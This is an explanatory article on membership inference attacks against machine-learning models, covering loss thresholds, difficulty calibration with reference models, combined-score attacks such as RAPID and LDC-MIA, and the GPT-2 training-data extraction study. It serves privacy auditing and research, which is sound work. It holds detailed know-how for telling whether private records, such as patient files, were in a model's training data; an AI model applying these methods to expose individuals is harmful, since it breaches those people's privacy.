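# Reference models in membership inference: correcting for sample difficulty, and what it costs

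## Why a low loss does not show that a record was trained on

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record, such as a photograph, a paragraph of text or a patient's file, was in a machine-learning model's training data. The model being attacked is the target model. Records in its training data are members, and all other records are non-members. Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, trace the idea to a 2008 study by Homer and colleagues, which detected one person's DNA in a complex mixture. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied it to machine learning. Using only the models' predictions, they attacked models of retail purchases that they had built with Google's and Amazon's commercial training services, and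 reached median accuracies of 94% and 74% respectively.

Many later attacks start from the target model's loss on the record, and most of the field's difficulties come from what the loss does not measure.

### Training, confidence and loss

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and outputs a probability for each possible label. Its confidence on a record is the probability p that it gives to the correct label, and its loss on the record is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where log is the natural logarithm. Better predictions have lower losses. A confidence of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, a confidence of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01.

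The training program takes a batch of records, computes the model's loss on them, and moves the model's parameters a little in the direction that lowers that loss. It repeats this for many batches.

The same scheme applies to language models, which predict a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss on a token as −log of its probability given all the tokens before it. The loss on a whole text is usually the average over its tokens.

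Each training update is computed to lower the loss on the members in the batch. It lowers the loss on non-members only to the extent that they resemble members, so members tend to end up with the lower loss. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, measured this gap on Llemr, a language model that answers questions about hospital records. The average loss was 1.962 over 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 2.216 over 10,000 pairs that its developers had held out.

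### The membership inference game

Researchers state the problem as a game between a challenger, who knows whether a record was trained on, and an adversary, who has to guess. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) gave an early version. The version below follows *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021).

1. The challenger draws a training set from some distribution of records and trains the target model on it.
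2. The challenger flips a coin and keeps the result hidden. This is the bit b. If b = 1, the challenger picks a record from the training set. If b = 0, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same distribution, one that is not in the training set.
3. The challenger hands the record to the adversary, along with its correct label.
4. The adversary may query the target model, which means submitting inputs and reading the outputs, and may draw more records from the distribution. Then the adversary guesses b.
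5. The adversary wins if the guess is right.

In the membership inference game, members and non-members come from the same distribution, so the adversary can learn whether a record is a member only through the model. Tests outside the laboratory easily break this condition. If all the members are old web pages and all the non-members are new ones, an adversary could win by checking dates, without using the model. The game's coin flip also makes a record equally likely to be a member or a non-member. In practice members are usually much rarer, so a positive verdict is less likely to be correct than the game suggests.

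The adversary may be a real attacker or a privacy auditor. Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model associated with a disease, where learning that a patient's clinical record was used in training can reveal that the patient has the disease. An auditor attacks a model, often their own employer's, to measure how much it leaks. Carlini and colleagues call this by far the most common way to audit a model. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) report that the American standards institute NIST and the British data regulator ICO both regard membership inference as a possible breach of confidentiality, but they themselves judge the threat weak under realistic conditions.

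People also want to know what a model was trained on for reasons unrelated to privacy. For example, a model's test score overstates its ability if the test questions were in its training data. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect whether given code files were in a language model's training data.

### The LOSS attack and how to score it

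The simplest membership inference attack, known as the LOSS attack, comes from Yeom and colleagues. It uses one threshold for all records and labels a record a member if the target model's loss on it is below that threshold. The attack needs one query per record. Yeom and colleagues set the threshold at the average training loss, which developers often publish.

The true-positive rate (TPR) of a membership inference attack is the share of members that it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and (1 − FPR). It equals the share of correct guesses when half of the records are members, so random guessing scores 50%.

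Moving the threshold trades one rate against the other. The ROC curve plots all the resulting pairs of rates, and the AUC is the area under that curve. An attack computes a membership score for each record, with a higher score meaning "more likely a member". For LOSS, the score is the loss with its sign reversed. The AUC is also the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

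Yeom and colleagues reported that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their attack found more than 99% of members, and 69.4% of the records it flagged were members. The second figure was close to the 72–74% that Shokri and colleagues had achieved by training 100 imitations of the target model, which they called shadow models (also known as reference models). But with equal numbers of members and non-members, Yeom and colleagues' results imply an FPR of roughly 44%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their attack found 99% of members, but only 50.5% of the records it flagged were members, so it must also have flagged some 97% of the non-members.

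Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to show that averages can hide this sort of failure. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same balanced accuracy, even though attack A exposes some people with certainty and attack B is useless.

Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10 (25,000 images), with the usual precautions against overfitting. It classified 92% of unseen images correctly. LOSS reached about 60% balanced accuracy against this classifier, compared with 50% for guessing. But among the 500 images (1%) with the lowest loss, where its "member" predictions should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time, about as often as guessing. Its "non-member" predictions for the 1% with the highest loss were all correct.

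LOSS did not beat chance at any FPR below 20%, and at an FPR of 0.1% it found 0% of the members. Against a CIFAR-100 model, which sorts the same kind of picture into a hundred classes, its balanced accuracy was higher, at 78%, but its TPR at 0.1% FPR was again 0.0%. Against a small language model, LOSS did no better than chance on either measure. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, note that attacks that train no reference models often do no better than random guessing against large language models.

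The result is lopsided because a classifier this good predicts most unseen images correctly, many of them with a confidence near 1, so members and non-members both tend to have low losses. A low loss is therefore hardly evidence either way. A high loss is good evidence against membership, because training has left hardly any members that the model gets badly wrong.

Carlini and colleagues conclude that researchers should report the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Katzy and colleagues instead ranked the entries in their competition by AUC because, they write, the field has not agreed on one acceptable FPR. Which metric is suitable depends on the purpose. Somebody cleaning a benchmark may accept discarding many clean files to catch most of the contaminated ones, so the middle of the ROC curve is relevant. Somebody who wants to say that a particular file was almost certainly in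 the training data needs a very low FPR, as Katzy and colleagues accept in their closing remarks. AUC is therefore a poor measure for questions about a single record.

LOSS also did poorly on AUC in that competition, scoring 0.594 against StarCoder2-3B, an open model for program code, after the organisers had removed files that a simple keyword classifier could sort correctly. On the hospital model, where the average losses of members and non-members differed by a quarter of a point, Nemecek and colleagues found an AUC of 0.539. At an FPR of 1%, LOSS caught 1.46% of members, or 146 correct flags for every 100 false ones if the two groups are the same size. The losses within each group evidently vary far more than the averages differ.

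### Two sentences in the wrong order

Two invented sentences show where the variation comes from. Suppose that a language model's training data do not contain the sentence "Thank you very much for your help on Sunday." They do contain "My aunt files her kettles by the year each one first leaked." The losses, also invented, might look like this:

| Sentence | In the training data? | Loss under the target model | Loss under a typical model without the sentence in its training data |
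|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks for Sunday | no | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The aunt's kettles | yes | 3.9 | 5.4 |

LOSS ranks the thank-you note as more likely to be a member than the kettles record, and no threshold fixes this, because any threshold high enough to flag the kettles record also flags the note.

The note has a low loss because thousands of similar sentences are in the training data, so its own absence made no difference. Watson and colleagues make the general point that a non-member can get a high membership score simply because the data distribution over-represents its type. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) holds that a single global threshold confuses easy non-members with true members. The last column separates the two sentences, since training lowered the loss on the kettles by 1.5 but did not lower the loss on the note.

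### Sample difficulty

That last column is sample difficulty: how badly a typical model that did not have the record in its training data predicts it. To make this exact, draw a training set from the same distribution as the target model's, leave the record x out, train a model by the same recipe as the target, and compute its loss on x. The difficulty of x is the average of that loss over many repetitions:

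difficulty(x) = average of loss(f, x) over models f trained on random datasets without x

*Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) earlier defined a similar quantity, the "consistency score", as the expected accuracy on a held-out record over training sets drawn from the distribution. Difficulty uses loss instead of accuracy, so harder records have higher difficulty but lower consistency scores. Both depend on the training distribution as well as the record, so a Finnish proverb is hard for models trained on English but may be easy for models trained on Finnish.

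The target model's loss on a record combines the record's difficulty with any effect of training on it. An attacker can't determine the difficulty from this one number, so stronger attacks also use a second model.

Difficulty is easy to confuse with overfitting, which is a property of the model. Yeom and colleagues define overfitting through the average generalization error, which is the expected loss on fresh records minus the expected loss on training records, a single number for a whole training procedure. They prove that if the loss is at most B, an attack that answers "non-member" with probability proportional to the loss has a TPR minus FPR of exactly that error divided by B. Overfitting therefore determines how much such an attack gains on average, but not which records reveal their membership. *Discard the Dross and Select the Essential* (2026) observes that models with similar overall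 generalization can differ considerably in their membership signals on individual records.

Overfitting does not fully explain even the average leakage from a model. In experiments by Shokri and colleagues, a Google-built model overfitted less than an Amazon-built one but leaked more. The Google model had 99.9% accuracy on its training data and 65.6% on unseen data, while the Amazon model had 100% and 50.4%.

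The other confusion involves an outlier that is easy to fit once it is in the training data. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared the loss on individual images when the training data did and did not include them. They call an image an outlier if its loss is high when it is left out, which is difficulty in the sense above, and hard to fit if its loss stays fairly high even when it is included. An image can be either one without being the other.

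Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the memorization of a record as the probability that a model classifies it correctly when trained on it, minus that probability when trained without it. Take a photograph of a cat with the label "truck". Models trained without it will almost never answer "truck", so its difficulty is very high. A large network trained on it will usually learn the wrong label, so its memorization is high too. A blurred photograph that stays ambiguous even to models trained on it can be just as difficult with hardly any memorization, and its loss is then weak evidence of whether it was in the training data. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, Feldman and Zhang estimated memorization of at least 0.3 for about 32% of the training images, a mixture of atypical and mislabelled pictures.

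In image classifiers that fit nearly all their training data, the difficult records are usually also the memorized ones. Feldman and Zhang note that the consistency score for such models is typically one minus the memorization estimate. Large language models often make only one pass over their training data, and many members still have a high loss afterwards, so a difficult record is not necessarily easy to detect.

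## Subtracting a reference model's score

An attacker can estimate a record's difficulty by training some reference models and averaging their scores on the record. Watson and colleagues subtract that average from the target model's score:

calibrated score(x) = s(h, x) − average of s(g, x) over reference models g

Here h is the target model, x is the record with its label, and s is any membership score. The attacker trains each reference model g on other data from the same distribution as the target's training data. If s is the loss with its sign reversed, the calibrated score is the average reference loss minus the target model's loss. Some invented numbers:

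| Record | Target model's loss | Average reference loss | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy non-member | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Hard member | 0.80 | 2.30 | 1.50 |
| Easy member | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

LOSS would rank the easy non-member above the hard member, and subtraction reverses that order. The easy member still gets the same score as the easy non-member, because any model predicts it well whether or not it was in the training data. Subtraction can only detect members whose presence in the training data noticeably changed the target model's loss.

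### Earlier versions of the idea

In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018), Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues studied attacks on models that hardly overfit. They trained reference models with the target model's algorithm on random samples that left out the record under test, and measured those models' losses on that record. They estimated the probability that a model that had never seen the record would reach a loss as low as the target model's. If that probability was below a cutoff such as 0.01, they called the record a member.

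They attacked only records with few neighbours, meaning few other records that the reference models treated similarly, because a very similar record in the training data can lower the loss just as the record itself would. On MNIST, only 16 of 20,000 images qualified. For those 16, the attack succeeded in about 74% of the models, with a precision (the share of flagged records that really are members) of 93%. LOSS had reached 50.5% on the same kind of data, but it was applied to every image. The method was much weaker on census records. For 13 selected people, it succeeded in about 5% of models, with a precision of 74%.

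In *White-box vs Black-box*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) used theory to derive a separate loss threshold for each record. They tested these thresholds on a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 30 reference models, about half of them trained on any given image. Attack accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 77.1% for one threshold shared by all images. They thought the separate thresholds were hard to estimate and too similar to matter much, and they returned to a single threshold for their ImageNet experiment.

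That conclusion depended on the metric. When Carlini and colleagues later re-ran the per-record thresholds on their own CIFAR-10 models, the per-record attack had a lower balanced accuracy than LOSS (56.3% against 59.4%). But at an FPR of 0.1%, it identified 1.7% of members, while LOSS identified none.

### Why subtraction approximates the best possible attack

Sablayrolles and colleagues assume that training draws a model at random, with probability proportional to exp(−total training loss / T), so models that fit their training data well are more likely. T is a temperature, and a higher T makes the outcome more random.

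Suppose the training set is fixed except for a single record x. Let p(h) be the probability density of getting model h by training without x.

1. If x is a non-member, the density at the target model h is p(h).
2. If x is a member, training favours models that also fit x. The density becomes p(h) × exp(−loss(h, x)/T) / A(x), where A(x) is the average of exp(−loss(g, x)/T) over models g trained on the rest alone. Dividing by A(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.
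3. The ratio of these two densities is exp(−loss(h, x)/T) / A(x). Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the prior odds of membership to give the odds after seeing the model.
4. The logarithm of the ratio is (τ(x) − loss(h, x)) / T, where τ(x) = −T log A(x).

The term τ(x) is a kind of typical loss on x under models that were not trained on it, so the best attack compares the target model's loss on x with an estimate of how difficult x is. Because p(h) cancels in the third step, the attack depends on the target model only through its loss on x. Sablayrolles and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can read the model's parameters has no advantage over one who can only query it. Jebreel and colleagues cite this as a reason to review only query-based attacks.

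The formula of Watson and colleagues uses the plain average loss of the reference models in place of τ(x). By Jensen's inequality, this average is never smaller than τ(x). Using it therefore tends to overstate the evidence for membership, most of all when the reference models disagree.

The hard member above has a target loss of 0.80 and an average reference loss of 2.30. With T = 1, if every reference model has a loss of 2.30, τ is also 2.30 and the score stays at 1.50. If there are two reference models, with losses of 0.10 and 4.50, the average is still 2.30, but τ is only 0.78 and the score falls to −0.02. The lower score makes sense because one of two models that never saw the record predicted it better than the target did.

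Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, return to this theory and use reference models to estimate the exponential average itself. Their attack, BASE, needs much less compute than LiRA, Carlini and colleagues' attack that fits a score distribution for each record, and performs at least as well.

The argument needs two more approximations. First, the derivation holds the rest of the target's training set fixed. A real attacker does not know that data, so they use models trained on different data from the same distribution instead. Second, the exponential form is an assumption about how training behaves, which Watson and colleagues call a simplifying one, though it can be derived under certain conditions for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. They also say that the analysis extends to membership scores other than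 the loss. This is hard to reconcile with the cancellation in the third step, which implies that no other score should add anything to a well-calibrated loss.

### What Watson and colleagues tested

They used seven classification datasets: Hepatitis (155 records), German Credit, Adult (census data), MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (almost 1.3 million records). For each dataset they set aside a private part, trained the target model on half of it and kept the other half as non-members. The attacker used the remaining public part to train reference models and choose a threshold. Most experiments used one reference model with the target's hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and they stopped training it when its accuracy on held-out data peaked. They repeated the procedure five times with new random splits, or three times for ImageNet.

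They calibrated three scores. The loss score is the one used so far. The gradient norm is the length of the loss's gradient, which is small when the model already fits the record. The confidence score is the logarithm of the highest probability that the model gives to any label, whether or not that label is correct. This is a selection of their results, with accuracy measured on equal numbers of members and non-members:

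| Dataset | Score | AUC, raw | AUC, calibrated | Accuracy, raw | Accuracy, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | loss | 0.542 | 0.648 | 0.617 | 0.618 |
| CIFAR-10 | loss | 0.676 | 0.731 | 0.712 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-10 | gradient norm | 0.678 | 0.787 | 0.719 | 0.720 |
| CIFAR-100 | loss | 0.911 | 0.903 | 0.911 | 0.829 |
| CIFAR-100 | gradient norm | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | confidence | 0.852 | 0.707 | 0.820 | 0.731 |
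| ImageNet | loss | 0.547 | 0.557 | 0.542 | 0.545 |
| ImageNet | gradient norm | 0.540 | 0.511 | 0.538 | 0.518 |

On CIFAR-10 the calibrated gradient norm beats the calibrated loss by a wide margin, which the theory does not predict. Either real training departs from the exponential assumption, or one reference model gives too rough an estimate of difficulty for the theory to apply. Using ten reference models instead of one raised the AUC of the calibrated loss on CIFAR-10 only from 0.731 to 0.739, still below the gradient norm's 0.796. In calibration by forgetting, a variant that takes less compute, the attacker makes the reference model by continuing to train a copy of the target model on other data. In most cases this gave a smaller improvement.

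Carlini and colleagues re-tested subtraction with 256 reference models. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and 5.4% on CIFAR-100. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the CIFAR-10 result means thirteen correct flags for every false one. Balanced accuracy on images was lower than with LOSS, falling from 59.4% to 59.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.0% to 70.1% on CIFAR-100. For their small language model, it rose from 50.0% to 65.4%.

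Subtraction also works on image generators. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) covers models fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset) from an existing base model, and uses the base model's loss on an image as the difficulty estimate. This attack needs two queries per image and no captions, and it far outperformed CLiD, an attack that used 15 queries and full captions.

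### Why AUC rose while accuracy fell

Calibration lowered the accuracy of the loss score in four of the nine settings Watson and colleagues tested, including drops of 5.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.2 on CIFAR-100, although they describe it as not reducing accuracy. In their appendix, they use an attack simple enough to analyse by hand to explain how accuracy can fall while AUC rises.

The gap attack, from Yeom and colleagues, labels a record a member if the target model classifies it correctly. Its TPR is the model's accuracy on its training data, p_train, and its FPR is the model's accuracy on unseen data, p_test. The calibrated gap attack labels a record a member only if the target model classifies it correctly and the reference model does not.

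Suppose that the reference model's accuracy is p_test on both groups, since it trained on neither. Let ε₁ be the share of members that only the reference model gets right, and ε₂ the share of non-members that only the target model gets right. Then the calibrated gap attack has

- TPR = p_train − p_test + ε₁
- FPR = ε₂
- accuracy = ½ (1 + p_train − p_test + ε₁ − ε₂)

Without calibration, the gap attack has an accuracy of ½ (1 + p_train − p_test), so calibration changes accuracy by ½ (ε₁ − ε₂). Watson and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ε₁ was between 0% and 2%, while ε₂ was around 8% to 12%. Two models trained on different data often classify an unseen image differently, and each time only the target model is correct, the calibrated attack produces a false positive.

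Their CIFAR-10 models, for example, average 94.6% accuracy on training data and 74.0% on unseen data. The plain gap attack therefore flags 94.6% of members and 74.0% of non-members, for an accuracy of 60.3%. With ε₁ at 1% and ε₂ at 10%, the calibrated version flags 21.6% of members and 10% of non-members. Its accuracy drops to 55.8% because it misses so many members, but on a balanced set 68% of its flags are correct, compared with 56% for the plain attack.

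An attacker can still get the old accuracy by flagging every example that the target model classifies correctly. Calibration therefore adds a point to the ROC curve at a lower false positive rate and keeps the existing one, which raises the AUC in this example from 0.603 to 0.636. Watson and colleagues measured a rise from 0.66 to 0.71 for the gap attack on CIFAR-10.

After subtracting the reference model's score, the attacker has only the difference and cannot recover the raw loss from it, so the attacker no longer has the evidence against membership that a high loss provides.

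### Where subtraction does harm

The largest drop in the table is for the confidence score on CIFAR-100, where the AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.707. Watson and colleagues attribute it to confident mistakes. Suppose the target model correctly labels a member "otter" with a confidence of 0.95, and the reference model, which never saw the picture, labels it "seal" with the same confidence. The confidence score doesn't depend on which label is correct, so the difference is zero and a clear sign of membership is lost. Subtracting losses would have preserved it, since the reference model's loss on "otter" is high.

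For the gradient norm on ImageNet, the AUC fell from 0.540 to 0.511, barely above guessing. The signal was weak to begin with, and noise from the single reference model may have outweighed it.

He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?*, argue that noise of this kind is a general weakness of the method. They took an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and sorted records by the target model's loss into small (below 0.002), medium (up to 1) and large (1 and above). Calibration worked as intended for small losses, where the highest scores belonged mostly to members, but it made the scores less reliable for medium and large losses. Before calibration, a large loss marked a record as an almost certain non-member. Afterwards, about half of the large-loss non-members had much higher scores, some above 7.

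He and colleagues give two reasons. The attacker's data is only a sample, so a record may be easier or harder for models trained on that sample than for models trained on the distribution as a whole. The loss also depends on the particular parameters that a training run happens to produce. If the target model's score on x varies from run to run with variance σ_tar², and the reference model's score varies independently with variance σ_ref², the variance of the difference is

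σ_tar² + σ_ref²

For a non-member, the average difference should be near zero, but the spread is wider than for either score alone. Suppose the loss on a hard record is normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 2. The difference then has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so a non-member of this kind scores above 1.50, the score of the hard member in the first table, about 30% of the time. For an easy record, all models have a loss close to zero and the variance is tiny, so subtraction adds little noise. This is why the damage is concentrated among high-loss records. Averaging over more reference models reduces only σ_ref², because there is still only one target model.

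The theory above leads to a related conclusion, because on these same records the reference models disagree most and the plain average exceeds τ(x) by the most.

### Using the raw and the calibrated score together

A non-member with a target loss of 3.00 and a reference loss of 4.50 has a calibrated score of 1.50, the same as the hard member's. But its target loss is much higher than the hard member's 0.80, so it is probably a non-member. An attacker who keeps the target loss as well as the calibrated score can tell the two records apart.

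He and colleagues built an attack called RAPID on this observation. The attacker first trains a stand-in for the target model on some of their own data, so they know which records are its members. They then train four reference models on a different part of the data. For each record in the stand-in's training set, and for an equal number outside it, they compute the raw score and the calibrated score. They train a small neural network to predict membership from these two scores. They then compute the same two scores for the records in question, using the real target model, and apply the network. RAPID also averages the scores over eight queries per record, on slightly altered copies of the image, to reduce the noise from the target model's parameters.

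Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2024) independently developed a similar attack, LDC-MIA, in *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks*. It uses one stand-in and one reference model. Its small network also receives the record's label, because the best threshold differs between classes. On CIFAR-10, a threshold that identified member images of airplanes with few false positives worked badly for cats and deer.

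Shi and colleagues also adjust the calibrated score for some non-members that the raw loss cannot distinguish from members. The target model predicts these records well and the reference model predicts them badly, as if they were members. They suspect that the target's training data contain similar records. For each record, they count the similar records in the attacker's own data, by comparing the reference model's last-layer outputs, and divide the calibrated score by that count. This assumes that a record with many neighbours in the attacker's data also has many in the target's training data. The assumption is reasonable for common types of record but less convincing for the misleading non-members, because neighbours equally common in both datasets should have helped the reference model too.

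In the table below, "subtraction" is each team's re-run of Watson and colleagues' attack, and "both scores" is the team's own attack. VGG16 and DenseNet-121 are standard image classifier designs. The teams used different amounts of data, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Attack and target model | TPR at 0.1% FPR: LOSS | subtraction | both scores | AUC: LOSS | subtraction | both scores |
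|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPID, CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.0% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 0.643 | 0.629 | 0.776 |
| RAPID, CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 18.8% | 0.866 | 0.750 | 0.958 |
| LDC-MIA, CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.696 | 0.705 | 0.752 |
| LDC-MIA, CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 0.0% | 0.9% | 4.2% | 0.900 | 0.741 | 0.933 |

Subtraction alone had a lower AUC than LOSS in three of these four rows, whereas Watson and colleagues had found that it usually helped. The improvement in TPR at a low FPR is more consistent and appears in every row.

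Part of RAPID's lead comes from its repeated queries, so He et al. isolated the effect of the raw score by removing the extra queries and the random resampling of reference data. On CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, adding the raw loss to the calibrated loss still raised the AUC from 0.658 to 0.739 and the accuracy from 59.6% to 66.6%. Making the same addition to the version of LiRA that uses only models trained without the record raised its TPR at 0.1% FPR on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 4.5%, so fitting a distribution for each record had evidently not removed the high-loss false positives.

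RAPID helped less with language models. He and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of BERT to recognise paraphrases. On the smaller one, RAPID had an AUC of 0.745, compared with 0.654 for subtraction and 0.686 for the raw loss. On the larger one, its TPR at 0.1% FPR was 0.2%, no better than subtraction's. He and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already predicts most non-members well, which leaves few high-loss non-members for the raw score to correct.

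Shi and colleagues removed the inputs to their network one at a time. Leaving out the calibrated score hurt performance the most. Leaving out the raw score lowered the TPR at every FPR, and leaving out the label lowered it mainly at low FPRs. The effect of the label is a little surprising, because Carlini and colleagues had found that separate thresholds for each class did not help at low FPRs. The label may be useful only when combined with an estimate of each record's difficulty.

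More reference models did not improve LDC-MIA. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, its TPR at 1% FPR was 9.07% with two extra models and 8.97% with 256. LiRA's TPR was 2.38% with two, but it passed LDC-MIA's at 32 models and reached 21.32% with 256.

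## Using another existing language model as the reference

Training even one reference model to match a large language model is too expensive for most attackers. A cheaper option is to use an existing language model. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) did this with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

"Carlini-style" comparison can mean either of two attacks with the same first author. The method in the GPT-2 paper (USENIX Security 2021), cited as "Carlini et al., 2021", ranks texts by comparing the scores of two already trained models. LiRA, usually cited with the year 2022, needs many reference models trained specifically for the attack.

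### Perplexity

The 2021 method starts from perplexity, which is the average loss per token in exponential form:

perplexity(x) = exp(average loss per token of x)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1, the perplexity is 1. A perplexity of 10 means the model predicted the text about as well as someone guessing among ten equally likely tokens each time. The perplexity is 3.3 for the invented thank-you note, which has a loss of 1.2, and 49 for the kettles sentence, which has a loss of 3.9.

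The logarithm of a text's perplexity is its average loss, so ranking texts by perplexity is the same as the LOSS attack and has the same weakness, as *The Secret Sharer* (2018) had already pointed out.

### How the GPT-2 study worked

The attackers in this study wanted to recover GPT-2's training text but had no candidate records to test, so they generated a lot of text with the model and then tried to pick out the parts it had memorized. This second step is membership inference on the model's own output.

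The target was GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it for about 12 passes over 40 GB of web pages, and its loss on training data was only about 10% lower than on unseen data.

Carlini and colleagues first generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each with GPT-2 and inspected those with the lowest perplexity. They found the text of the MIT software licence and several hundred copies of a streaming site's user guidelines, which are memorized but also very common on the web. Many other samples were not memorized. They repeated a phrase such as "I love you" and had low perplexity because GPT-2 gives repetition a high probability.

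For the main experiment they generated 600,000 samples in three batches of 200,000. The first batch started from an empty prompt. The second did too, but with much more randomness in the first 20 tokens, to make the samples more varied. The third started from 5 to 10 tokens of text that the team had collected from the web. They ranked each batch by six measures, and for all six a low value suggests memorization:

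- **Perplexity:** the perplexity of the sample under GPT-2 XL.
- **Small:** the log-perplexity under GPT-2 XL divided by the log-perplexity under GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters.
- **Medium:** the same ratio with GPT-2 Medium, which has 334 million parameters.
- **zlib:** the log-perplexity under GPT-2 XL divided by the number of bits that the sample takes up after compression with zlib, a standard file-compression program.
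- **Lowercase:** the perplexity of the sample under GPT-2 XL divided by the perplexity of the same sample in lower case.
- **Window:** the lowest perplexity that GPT-2 XL reaches on any 50 consecutive tokens of the sample.

Only Small and Medium use a second language model. The zlib measure instead uses a compression program, which has no training data. Repetitive text such as "I love you, I love you" compresses to very few bits, which raises the ratio and moves the text down the ranking. The formula divides an average per token by a total number of bits, so it ranks longer texts higher. This hardly mattered for samples that were all 256 tokens long, but it could distort a ranking of texts of different lengths.

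The lowercase measure flags text that the model predicts well only with its original capitalization. The window measure finds short memorized passages inside otherwise ordinary text, but it does not correct for difficulty.

### What each measure found

Ranking each of the three batches by six measures gave 18 rankings. From the top 1,000 samples in each ranking, the team took 100, mostly from near the top, and skipped near-duplicates. One of four authors searched the web for each of the 1,800 samples, and GPT-2's developers then checked the samples against the training data. In total, 604 different samples were memorized text. The table shows how many of each 100 samples were memorized.

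| Measure | Web-text prompt | Empty prompt | More randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | 67 | 59 | 46 |
| Small | 58 | 41 | 42 |
| Lowercase | 60 | 53 | 22 |
| Window | 58 | 33 | 28 |
| Medium | 45 | 38 | 33 |
| Perplexity | 39 | 9 | 3 |

Every comparison did better than perplexity alone, and zlib did best in all three batches. Carlini and colleagues call the best result, 67%, a true-positive rate, but this measure is usually called precision. The study's true-positive rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many of the other 598,200 samples were memorized.

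The measures also found different kinds of text. Carlini and colleagues sorted the memorized samples by hand. Of the 172 that zlib found, 31 were licences, terms of use or copyright notices, and one was a high-entropy string, such as a random identifier. Small found 12 licences and similar notices and 13 high-entropy strings among 141 samples, and Medium found 8 notices and 10 strings among 116. We would expect this from how the measures work. A licence is ordinary English prose that zlib cannot compress especially well, so GPT-2 XL's near-perfect prediction of it stands out. GPT-2 Small also predicts a famous licence well, so the ratio between the two models is not unusual.

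### Ratios and differences

Small and Medium divide one loss by another, whereas the calibrated score of Watson and colleagues subtracts them. These invented losses show how much that can matter:

| Text | Loss, large model | Loss, small model | Large ÷ small | Small − large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a nearly memorized notice | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B: a partly memorized letter | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
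| C: the numbers from 1 to 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The ratio ranks the notice first, then the numbers, then the letter. The difference ranks the letter first and the numbers last. The numbers come second by ratio because both of their losses are close to zero, where a tiny gap can produce a large ratio.

The difference is better supported in theory as evidence of membership, since it approximates the best attack under the assumptions of Sablayrolles and colleagues. The ratio is lowest when the large model's loss is close to zero, which gives it a practical advantage for extraction because it favours text that the model can recite almost exactly.

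A ratio of perplexities equals exp(difference of losses), so it ranks texts exactly as the difference does. The ratio of log-perplexities, which the GPT-2 study used, gives a different order. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) kept that version. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tests a reference-based attack credited to "Carlini et al., 2021" but subtracts the losses. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) does the same under the name R-Loss. Results for "the Carlini attack" may therefore come from a formula that is not in the GPT-2 paper.

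### When the reference model's training data include the record

Difficulty, as defined earlier, is a typical model's loss on a record it was not trained on. OpenAI trained all the GPT-2 models on the same dataset, so GPT-2 Small and Medium do not meet this condition for any document in it. For those documents, they are IN models, meaning reference models trained with the record.

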